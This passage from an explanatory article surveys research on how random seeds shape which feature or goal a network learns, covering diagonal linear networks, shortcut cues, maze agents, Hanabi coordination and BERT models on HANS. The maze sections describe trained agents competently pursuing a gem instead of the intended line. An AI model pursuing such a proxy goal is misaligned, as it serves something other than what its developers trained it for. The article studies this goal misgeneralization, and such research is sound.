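f(x) = w₁^L x₁ + w₂^L x₂

This is a diagonal linear network with shared weights, a model that *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) also analyses. The output is still a weighted sum of the two features, but the weights no longer change at the same speed. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight follows:

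dwᵢ/dt = L · r · wᵢ^(L−1),  where r = 1 − w₁^L − w₂^L

The remaining error r is the same for both features. When L is at least 2, the factor wᵢ^(L−1) is larger for the weight that started larger, so that weight grows faster. As before, the weights start at 0.12 and 0.10.

With two layers, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Their ratio therefore stays at 1.2, and the ratio of the effective weights stays at 1.2² = 1.44. Training stops when the effective weights add up to 1:

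w₁² = 1.44 / 2.44 ≈ 0.59  and  w₂² = 1 / 2.44 ≈ 0.41

With three layers, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the weight. Dividing the equation by −wᵢ² gives:

d(1/wᵢ)/dt = −3r

The right-hand side is the same for both features, so the difference between 1/w₂ and 1/w₁ stays at its initial value, 10 − 8.33 = 1.67. The final weights must preserve this difference and satisfy w₁³ + w₂³ = 1. Solving numerically gives w₁ ≈ 0.98 and w₂ ≈ 0.37, so the effective weights are about 0.95 and 0.05.

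The table adds ordinary linear regression (L = 1) and a four-layer network. The last column gives the output with the two starting values swapped.

| Layers | Final effective weights | Output on (+1, −1) | Output with starting values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 and 0.49 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.59 and 0.41 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.999 and 0.001 | +0.998 | −0.998 |

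Every network in the table fits the training data perfectly. If we take the sign of the output as the network's answer, swapping the starting values reverses the answer on (+1, −1) at every depth. With one layer, the output is so close to zero that the reversal hardly matters, but with three or four layers, the output nearly equals the value of one feature. In every row, the outputs of the original network and its swapped version average to zero, even though no individual deeper network gives an output near zero.

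In the three-layer network, the size of the starting weights matters as well as their ratio. If they start at 0.012 and 0.010, the ratio is unchanged, but the losing feature's final effective weight falls from about 0.05 to about 0.0002. Shrinking the starting weights in this way makes no difference in the two-layer network, where only the ratio matters.

This fits a wider pattern in diagonal networks. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) uses the same weight-shared model and reports that deeper networks tend more strongly towards sparse solutions, which use few features. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) finds that this tendency appears as the starting weights approach zero, and that depth affects how small they have to be. Practical networks have nonlinear activation functions between their layers, and their features share hidden units, so the numbers in the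 table don't carry over to them. The example shows only that ordinary gradient descent can turn a 20% difference in starting weights into almost complete reliance on one feature.

### When one feature has a head start

Real features are rarely exactly symmetric. One may be more visible, occur in more examples or be simpler to compute, and even a modest advantage can outweigh the effect of the starting weights.

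Suppose feature 1 in the three-layer network is 1.5 times as strong, so that it takes the values +1.5 and −1.5 instead of +1 and −1. Its gradient is then 1.5 times as large, and 1/w₁ falls 1.5 times as fast. If feature 1 also starts with the larger weight, it ends up contributing about 99% of the output on the training examples. If the starting weights are swapped, it still contributes about 93%. Feature 1 therefore controls the output of both networks when the features disagree, and the random start affects only how strongly it does so.

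When feature 1 is only 1.1 times as strong, the starting weights again determine which feature dominates. If feature 2 starts at 0.12 and feature 1 at 0.10, feature 2 ends up contributing about 86% of the output despite being weaker. For small starting weights, the dominant feature is roughly the one with the larger product of strength and starting weight. A random seed can therefore make the weaker feature dominate only if the ratio of its starting weight to the stronger feature's is greater than the ratio of the stronger feature's strength to its own.

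Colour and shape are further from the ideal case because there may be no swap of weights that exchanges them. A network can read colour from a single pixel, but it has to combine many pixels to recognize a shape. Exchanging two sets of weights will not turn a colour detector into a shape detector, so the proof of the even split does not apply to mazes where every goal is both yellow and a line. Different seeds could still produce each preference in these mazes, but not necessarily equally often.

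An early lead can also stop the network from learning the other feature, an effect known as gradient starvation. Once the network classifies an example correctly using one feature, the error on that example shrinks, and so does the gradient that would have strengthened other features. The shared factor r in the equations above has this effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units was trained to classify points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the two classes, the network used only their horizontal position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not make it use the vertical position too.

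### Which cue wins when several predict equally well

The best-known test suggests that networks are often clearly more likely to learn some features than others that are equally predictive, which would leave random initial weights less influence over which one is learned. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues each identified the correct class perfectly. In one set of simple drawings, the cues were colour, shape, size and orientation. There were three classes, and all the drawings in a class shared the same category of every cue, so a network could reach full accuracy by using any one of them.

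The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of the cues and scored the answers against each cue separately. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3%, the chance rate, for each of the other cues. They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starts: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer.

All three networks strongly preferred colour to the other cues. The fully connected network and the vision transformer followed it almost exclusively, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the competing cues, the networks preferred size. On photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity, as labelled in the dataset, to gender and gender to age, but these preferences were weaker. None of these three cues fully explained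 the networks' accuracy on the faces, so the networks probably also used something the researchers had not labelled.

The order of preference varied little between random starts. For the networks that followed colour almost perfectly, a single run that followed shape instead would have lowered the average colour score to about 93%. But ten runs are too few to rule out exceptions. If a quarter of all random starts produced networks that followed a different cue, a set of ten runs would include none of them about 6% of the time.

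Scimeca and colleagues attribute the networks' order of preference to the complexity of the cues. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This ranking matches the networks' preferences. They suggest this is because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. The theory they draw on gives an upper limit on the chance that random weights produce a given function, and this limit falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex. However, the theory concerns randomly chosen weights, and training may not reach solutions in the same proportions.

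Another experiment by Scimeca and colleagues shows that the initial weights can matter even when ordinary seeds all give the same result. They first trained networks on data where only one cue predicted the label, so that each network relied on that cue. They then disturbed the weights by different amounts and retrained the networks. Networks that started near a shape, size or orientation solution tended to keep using that cue, but larger disturbances increasingly led them back to colour. Networks that started near a colour solution kept using colour even after large disturbances. Some starting points therefore lead to the less preferred cues, but Scimeca and colleagues found that ordinary random initialization rarely, if ever, produces one.

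They also joined a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curve through weight space along which the training loss stayed close to zero. Along the curve, the network switched from one cue to the other. Such switches were usually abrupt, and this one came near the orientation end. Moving along the curve barely affects performance on the training data but changes the network's answers on new combinations of cues, as a symmetry in H but not in K would.

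An earlier experiment with a different pair of cues also found a consistent preference. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) generated black-and-white images in three classes. The class determined both where a scatter of pixels tended to fall and which combination of small "+" and "x" symbols appeared. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units, trained on images with both cues, classified 96% of images correctly from the scatter alone and 33% from the symbols alone, averaged over five runs. Networks with up to ten hidden layers showed the same general pattern.

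Low accuracy on the symbols alone may be partly due to images without the scatter being unlike those the network was trained on. A second test avoided this problem by using images with both cues, 23% of which had a scatter from the wrong class. The network scored about 76%, close to the 77% of images with a correct scatter, so it was following the scatter when the cues disagreed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define a shortcut. It calls one feature a shortcut relative to another if the network wrongly relies more on the first in examples where the two conflict.

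Networks also learned the preferred cue much faster, needing about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter on its own and about 849 to learn the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on whichever solution it can reach sooner.

They then made the scatter less reliable by making it misleading in 23% of the training images. Networks with 100 hidden units now learned both cues, scoring 85% on the symbols alone and 77% on the scatter alone. Both averages had very small errors across the five runs, so the runs did not split between using the symbols and using the scatter. Weakening the preferred cue produced a mixture within each network, more like the two-layer example than the four-layer one. Wolnitza and Dellen tried only one level of unreliability, so seeds might still split at another level.

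The choice of optimizer can also affect which feature controls behaviour. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares how several optimizers handle competition between features and distinguishes the responses they share from those that depend on the optimizer. The 2021 study trained the vision transformer with stochastic gradient descent and the other two networks with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Colour came first with both optimizers, so a gap as large as the one between colour and orientation can persist across optimizers as well as seeds.

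## Do agents trained from different seeds pursue different goals?

The seed made almost no difference to which cue was followed by image classifiers, but it can make a large difference to which cue an agent follows. Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained a maze-running agent hundreds of times, changing only the seed, and in some tests some of the agents went to a line while the rest went to a gem. Much of this difference seems to come from which colour channel of the image an agent relies on, rather than from a general preference for colour or shape.

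### The original yellow-line result

The study started from the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent saw each maze as an image and could move in four directions. It earned 10 points for reaching a yellow line, and the episode ended when it did so or after 500 steps. The mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and their layout, background pattern and goal position varied at random. Agents from several training runs with different seeds preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the preference did not look like an accident of one run.

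When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result with the original code, they noticed that the program can erase objects when it shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. When the agent could not see the red line, going to the gem was no evidence that it preferred colour to shape. The red line also contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line used in training.

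### A hundred agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents for each condition and test each one on the same 1,000 new mazes.

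The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and an agent moving at random about 96, so the researchers could tell from the step count whether an agent could still navigate. To measure how often an agent heading for one object runs into the other by accident, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

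On the original patterned backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the earlier experiment. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem, and most could still navigate. When the line was blue, some agents navigated much worse.

These results are hard to explain as a choice between colour and shape. The green line and the red line have the same shape, and neither is yellow. An agent that followed shape should choose either line over the gem, and an agent that followed yellow should choose neither.

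### How a colour channel can look like a taste for shape

The agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids. During training, the agent can find the line through either grid and earn the same reward. On a black background, the test objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
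|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

Suppose an agent relies on the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can see only the gem and goes there, so it seems to follow colour. An agent that relies on the red channel sees both objects, and the line looks exactly like the training goal. If it goes to the line, it seems to follow shape. With a green line instead of a red one, the apparent preferences swap, so the same agent can seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other.

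On patterned backgrounds, an object that is dark in one channel can still stand out against a bright pattern. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the red and green lines gave such different results because the patterns are not equally bright in all three channels. When they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike.

They then gave these agents a direct choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, as expected from the symmetry argument for equally predictive features, because red and green are nearly interchangeable in this task. Many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The colours are not exactly interchangeable, however, since agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers suggest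 that the colours of the walls or of the agent's own image may be responsible.

If the choice of channel explains the apparent preference for colour or shape, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with an agent's preference between the two lines accounting for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

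Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the other 44%, because with 1,000 test mazes per agent, chance would shift a measured preference by only about 1.6 percentage points. Some of this variation may come from differences in how strongly agents respond to shape within a channel. In the red channel, a red line and a yellow gem are equally bright, so an agent that responded only to brightness would not prefer either. An agent that consistently favours the line must also respond to something like its shape.

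One agent, Agent-8894 (named after its seed), clearly doesn't fit the channel explanation. It preferred the green line to the red line, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on the green channel could not have detected the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned the shape of the line and a weaker preference for green.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one colour channel, so they expected no split. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went to each, and the researchers could not explain why. In other tests, agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they responded to those lines as they did to walls. A yellow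 line contains green, so the same avoidance might have pushed some agents towards the gem, but no experiment tested this.

The paper's abstract attributes the agents' behaviour to the choice of colour channel. The experiments support the weaker claim in its conclusion, that this choice explains only part of the behaviour.

### Rare outliers among 512 agents

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. They chose white, which appears in all three colour channels, giving an agent more ways to find the goal. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, then searched the results by sorting them and by using several outlier-detection tools.

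Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. The gem matched the training goal in all three colour channels, while the line matched its shape but only two of its colour channels. Two other agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and navigated well in every test. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single channel.

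Searching through thousands of measurements makes unusual behaviour easier to find, so the list does not show that any particular oddity was likely in advance. Sampling noise can explain some of them. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but these preferences were all so weak that Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismissed the cycle as a statistical artefact. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes is much harder to dismiss as noise. But with only one such agent among 512, the true rate could be well below one in a thousand or as high as about one in a hundred.

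### How much the seed explains

The maze study shows that repeating the same training procedure can produce agents that competently go to different objects. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the training mazes, so separating the two causes would require training several agents with different initial weights on the same sequence of mazes. Even then, the agents' random moves could lead them to learn from different situations in the same mazes.

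Some of the differences are also weaker evidence about goals because the agents lost capability. An agent that wanders for 60 steps before touching a red line is barely pursuing it. The clearest evidence comes from the test of the green line against the yellow gem, where most agents navigated well. But the researchers show the results as scatter plots without counting the agents on each side, so the finding can't be stated more precisely than "many".

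Ramanauskas and Şimşek also acknowledge that their mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that work from images to have real preferences between colour and shape, even if the agents in their mazes did not.

Better training on the same mazes would not determine which colour channel an agent uses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which an adversary looks for the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible against such an adversary must also do well when the intended and proxy goals require different behaviour. This holds only if the adversary can create such situations. In mazes where the only object is a yellow line, agents that use the red channel and agents that use the green channel both earn full reward, so the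 adversary cannot find a maze where either falls short.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young asked how well an agent's training history predicts its preferences in unfamiliar situations. Their agents first learned to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Many then trained on a different goal in a second stage, and some trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The main analysis covered 108 agents, and a larger dataset with distractors brought the total to 298. The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including two shapes that never appeared in training, for 100 episodes per pair.

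They first checked whether each agent's choices were coherent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, and the difference between two scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Agents trained on only one or two goals therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between during training.

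This accuracy figure measures consistency within one agent. An agent that always went to crosses would do as well on this test as one that always went to red objects, so high accuracy does not show that agents trained from different seeds would have the same preferences.

Agents usually kept a preference learned in the first stage of training through the second, even if the second goal lacked the preferred feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for it became stronger, and the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross would value red more and the cross shape less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

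Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten hidden ("latent") numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network, and simulates how training changes those ten numbers. Each simulated step makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal, and this also changes the value of other objects in proportion to their similarity to the goal.

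Let g and z be lists of zeros and ones that mark the features of the training goal and of another object. A table M, fitted to the behaviour of all the agents, gives the similarity between each pair of features. If the latent numbers start at zero and a single training stage runs until they stop changing, the value of z is:

v(z) = (1/τ) · (z·Mg) / (g·Mg)

The number τ sets how much randomness remains in the agent's choices, and the fitted value is 0.698. The training goal therefore ends with a value of 1/0.698, or about 1.43. After training on a red cross, the fitted table gives a blue cross 63% of that value and a red plus sign 29%. The model predicts that an agent choosing between these two objects would go to the blue cross about 62% of the time. (The full model starts the latent numbers slightly below zero, so its own prediction would differ a little.)

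The simulation starts a second training stage from the latent numbers that the first stage produced. The model could predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages even when it was fitted only to agents trained in one. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse, but ignoring the first stage made them much worse.

The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the episodes where the agent reached neither object. Random guessing would be right half the time. The calculation does not depend on the seed, so the model predicts the same preferences for every agent with the same training history.

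This puts an indirect limit on how much seeds could matter, because predictions from training history alone could not have been so accurate if seeds had reversed most preferences at random. For a rough estimate, we can compare how far three methods' predicted choices were from the observed ones. Giving every outcome equal probability produced an error of 0.368, the model's predictions produced 0.151, and scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices produced 0.092. Training history therefore accounts for about four fifths of the improvement that individual scores achieve over equal probabilities. The rest could come from seeds, flaws in the model or both.

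Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure seed variation directly, but they argue that their many related training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. For example, red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so agents trained on a red cross and a blue cross should behave the same way with the colours swapped. Averaging over such histories makes the general patterns more reliable, but it does not show how often two agents with the same history would behave differently. The agents are also not all independent. Among those trained without distractors, the 96 two-stage agents began as copies of 12 one-stage agents, so a chance outcome in one early run could affect eight later agents.

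The overall accuracy could also obscure differences between seeds on a few important tests. Many pairs are easy to predict because only one object resembles the training goal. If seeds affected only the pairs in which one object has the goal's colour and the other has its shape, the overall accuracy would hardly change.

The two maze studies are therefore compatible. Agents trained on a yellow line could use either of two almost equivalent colour channels, whereas each of Brown and Young's coloured goals appeared in only one channel, so their agents did not face the same arbitrary choice. This explanation calls for caution, because the agents trained on a red line also had only one channel to use, yet they split for unexplained reasons.

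### Conventions that fail with a new partner

Seeds have a clearer effect when several options are exactly interchangeable and two agents have to choose the same one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9.

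In self-play, one learning program controls both agents during training. The two agents can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time, and a run with a different seed may settle on a different lever. If one agent from each run is then paired, they match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. They would have scored higher if both had chosen the 0.9-point lever, but self-play gives them no reason to choose it.

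Agents that choose different levers still have the same goal in the behavioural sense, because every agent has learned to match its partner. The seed determines only the convention an agent uses to do so. Behaviour therefore still depends on the seed, and pairing an agent with a new partner exposes the difference, just as a new maze can reveal whether an agent follows the red or green channel.

The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about the colours and numbers of their cards, and try to build a stack of five cards in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can also give hints meanings that are not in the rules. In one pair of separately trained agents, a hint about a particular colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your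 second card" to the other.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with each other. Seeds alone don't explain this drop, because the agents used four network designs with three seeds each. Only 2 of each agent's 11 possible partners shared its design. Another self-play agent's score fell from 23.99 to 20.99 when its partners differed from it only in seed. The researchers had chosen that agent because it did well with other partners, so a typical drop may have been larger. Even so, the comparison suggests that differences in design may have caused much of the SAD agents' drop.

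### How other-play removes the arbitrary choice

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which prevents agents from relying on names that an independent partner might use differently. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming the options that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. A symmetry of the lever game can swap the names of the nine better levers in any way, but it must leave the 0.9-point lever's name unchanged. A symmetry of Hanabi can swap the names of the five colours.

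Training then works as follows:

1. Before each game, the program chooses a random renaming for each player.
2. Each player sees the game and acts under its own names, without knowing those of its partner.
3. Training rewards the policy, the rule that determines the agent's actions, for its score under these conditions.

If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and r(π₂) is the second policy with its options renamed, the method maximizes the average score over all renamings r:

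J_OP = average over r of J(π₁, r(π₂))

Always choosing "lever 3" now earns 1 point only when the random names match, so it averages 1/9 of a point. Renaming never changes which lever is the 0.9-point one, so choosing that lever always earns 0.9. Other-play therefore selects it, and separately trained agents also chose it in tests with 30 seeds.

In Hanabi, the researchers also tried an auxiliary task, which trained the agent to predict whether each of its own cards was playable. The average scores were:

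| Training method | With training partner | With other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the training partner barely changed between methods, so no one could have told from them how much the methods would differ with new partners. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, even though the task does not use the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private conventions.

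Twenty people recruited from a board-game club also each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the other-play agent scored higher for 15 of the 20 card decks and tied for two.

### When other-play leaves a tie

Even with other-play, the seed can determine which convention agents learn. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, demonstrate this using a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different ones. After the first round, each sees what the other chose.

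The players have no shared names for the levers, so they can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can use that lever as a reference point and guarantee a match in the second round, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they do not match, they guess again. Both plans earn an average of 0.5 points per game and are equally good under other-play. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average falls to −0.5.

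Renaming the levers cannot break this tie because "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing under any names. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, agents from different runs learned incompatible plans. They suggest the same flaw may explain why the agents trained with SAD and other-play still scored more than 8 points lower in Hanabi with other agents than with their training partners.

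Their fix adds a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies with other-play, scores them all with the same function and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the experiments, this function was a small neural network with fixed random weights. Its input was records of play in a form that did not depend on the names of the levers or the players. Choosing from up to 32 policies brought the game scores of independently trained pairs close to the theoretical best. The researchers also proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal when developers can agree on a training algorithm but not on names.

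Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless considered the repair unsatisfactory. The fixed random weights are themselves an arbitrary convention that every developer has to adopt in advance, and coordination between strangers was supposed to work without one. In another of their games, the best other-play policies have one particular player switch levers after a failed match, although nothing makes that player the natural choice. Having both players guess again seems more sensible, but it scores lower, so other-play never learns it and no tie-breaking rule could select it. They propose a stricter test, in which developers may share general ideas but not code, parameters or seeds.

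More recent work lets agents settle the choice during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must choose the same card out of five. Each player sees the cards in a different order and with different colours. Other-play prevents the agents from always choosing "red" or "left", but gives them no other way to agree on a card.

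MATE adds a map of where each agent's network attends in the image. The agents have seven steps to respond to each other's maps before they make their final choice in private. During training, an extra objective encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents can then settle on a card during the game, even though neither has learned to favour a particular one.

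MATE achieved the highest scores between independently trained agents in the card game and in two harder tasks, collecting apples and cooking. However, it works only if agents can see each other's attention maps, and its training needs an object detector to identify which parts of the image matter. Benintendi and colleagues cite another 2026 approach, by Forkel and colleagues, that does not require knowing the game's symmetries. It strongly rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training, and it achieved the best reported Hanabi scores between agents that differed only in seed.

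## Do classifiers and language models also split by seed?

Classifiers can also split by seed, but the split often shows up only on certain kinds of test. The best-known case involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers usually adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on labelled examples.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence entails another (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The runs used the same training sentences and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

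The 100 models behaved very similarly on new sentences of the same kind as the training data. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the examples.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, the first tends to entail the second. A model can therefore do well by answering "entails" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. HANS includes pairs for which this answer is wrong, and accuracy on those pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks this down by sentence type.

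| Type | Example of a false entailment | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
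| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Sampling noise can't explain these ranges. Even with only 100 sentences in a test, noise would give the scores a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, but the standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points. The seed did not matter for passives, which all 100 models failed. Random guessing would score 50%, so even the best models were far from mastering the other types.

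The scores also formed more of a spread than two distinct groups. Across all five types, they averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If every model had scored either 5% or 55%, with the same average, the standard deviation would have been about 25 points. Later researchers still divided the models into a group that used syntax and a group that largely ignored word order, and *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

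### Underspecification

McCoy and colleagues started every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained BERT weights, and they expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretraining a larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, from five seeds and fine-tuning each model 20 times.

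Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs again stayed within about one percentage point, while accuracy on HANS varied much more. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so fine-tuning did not erase the effect of the pretraining seed. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would have been little better than choosing at random for getting high accuracy on HANS.

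With the same design, the models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. Their accuracy at working out which person a pronoun referred to ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also measured how strongly each model linked professions with gender. The correlation between this measure and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing only the seeds produced about as much variation as changing the type of model.

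D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on new data of the training kind. Such models may still behave differently on other data. A simple example is a forecast made early in an epidemic, when infections grow at a rate of about:

β − 1/D

Here β measures how quickly the disease spreads, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This is 0.1 per day if β is 0.2 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2. But in the standard epidemic model, about 15% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When the researchers fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which forecast they got.

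They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. Such a conflict can arise because doctors often draw on the skin around a growth they suspect is cancerous. If the ink carries information that the rest of the photograph lacks, the most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use it, and every seed should lead to the same fault. With underspecification, the data are compatible with both a good and a bad solution, so different seeds may lead to different ones.

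Comparing seeds can therefore reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. In the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, the data didn't determine which cue a network should use, yet the seed had little effect on which one it used.

Image classifiers do vary by seed in other ways, such as how well they handle altered photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on photographs with altered brightness, so the seed affected some kinds of robustness much more than others.

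### Two rules that agree on every training example

It is hard to list all the rules that fit a training set of sentences or photographs, but researchers have more control over this in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six types of network were each trained 100 times on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule every time. In others, the trained network strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest.

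*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports a similar contrast for a task that a network can solve either by counting or by tracking a nested structure. LSTMs, older networks that read a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the nested rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and training settings. Whether different seeds lead to different rules therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

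Another experiment used groups from mathematics. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. Two different operations on the same elements can give the same answer for many pairs. Suppose that each element is a pair of numbers (h, k), where h is 0, 1 or 2 and k is 0 or 1, and that sums wrap round as on a clock. One operation always adds:

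(h₁, k₁) ∗ (h₂, k₂) = (h₁ + h₂, k₁ + k₂)

Both operations add h₁ and h₂ when k₁ is 0. When k₁ is 1, one still adds them, but the other subtracts h₂ from h₁. The operations agree on 24 of the 36 possible pairs. They disagree on (1, 1) and (1, 0), for example, where adding gives (2, 1) and subtracting gives (0, 1). A network that trains only on the 24 pairs gets no information about which operation is correct for the other 12.

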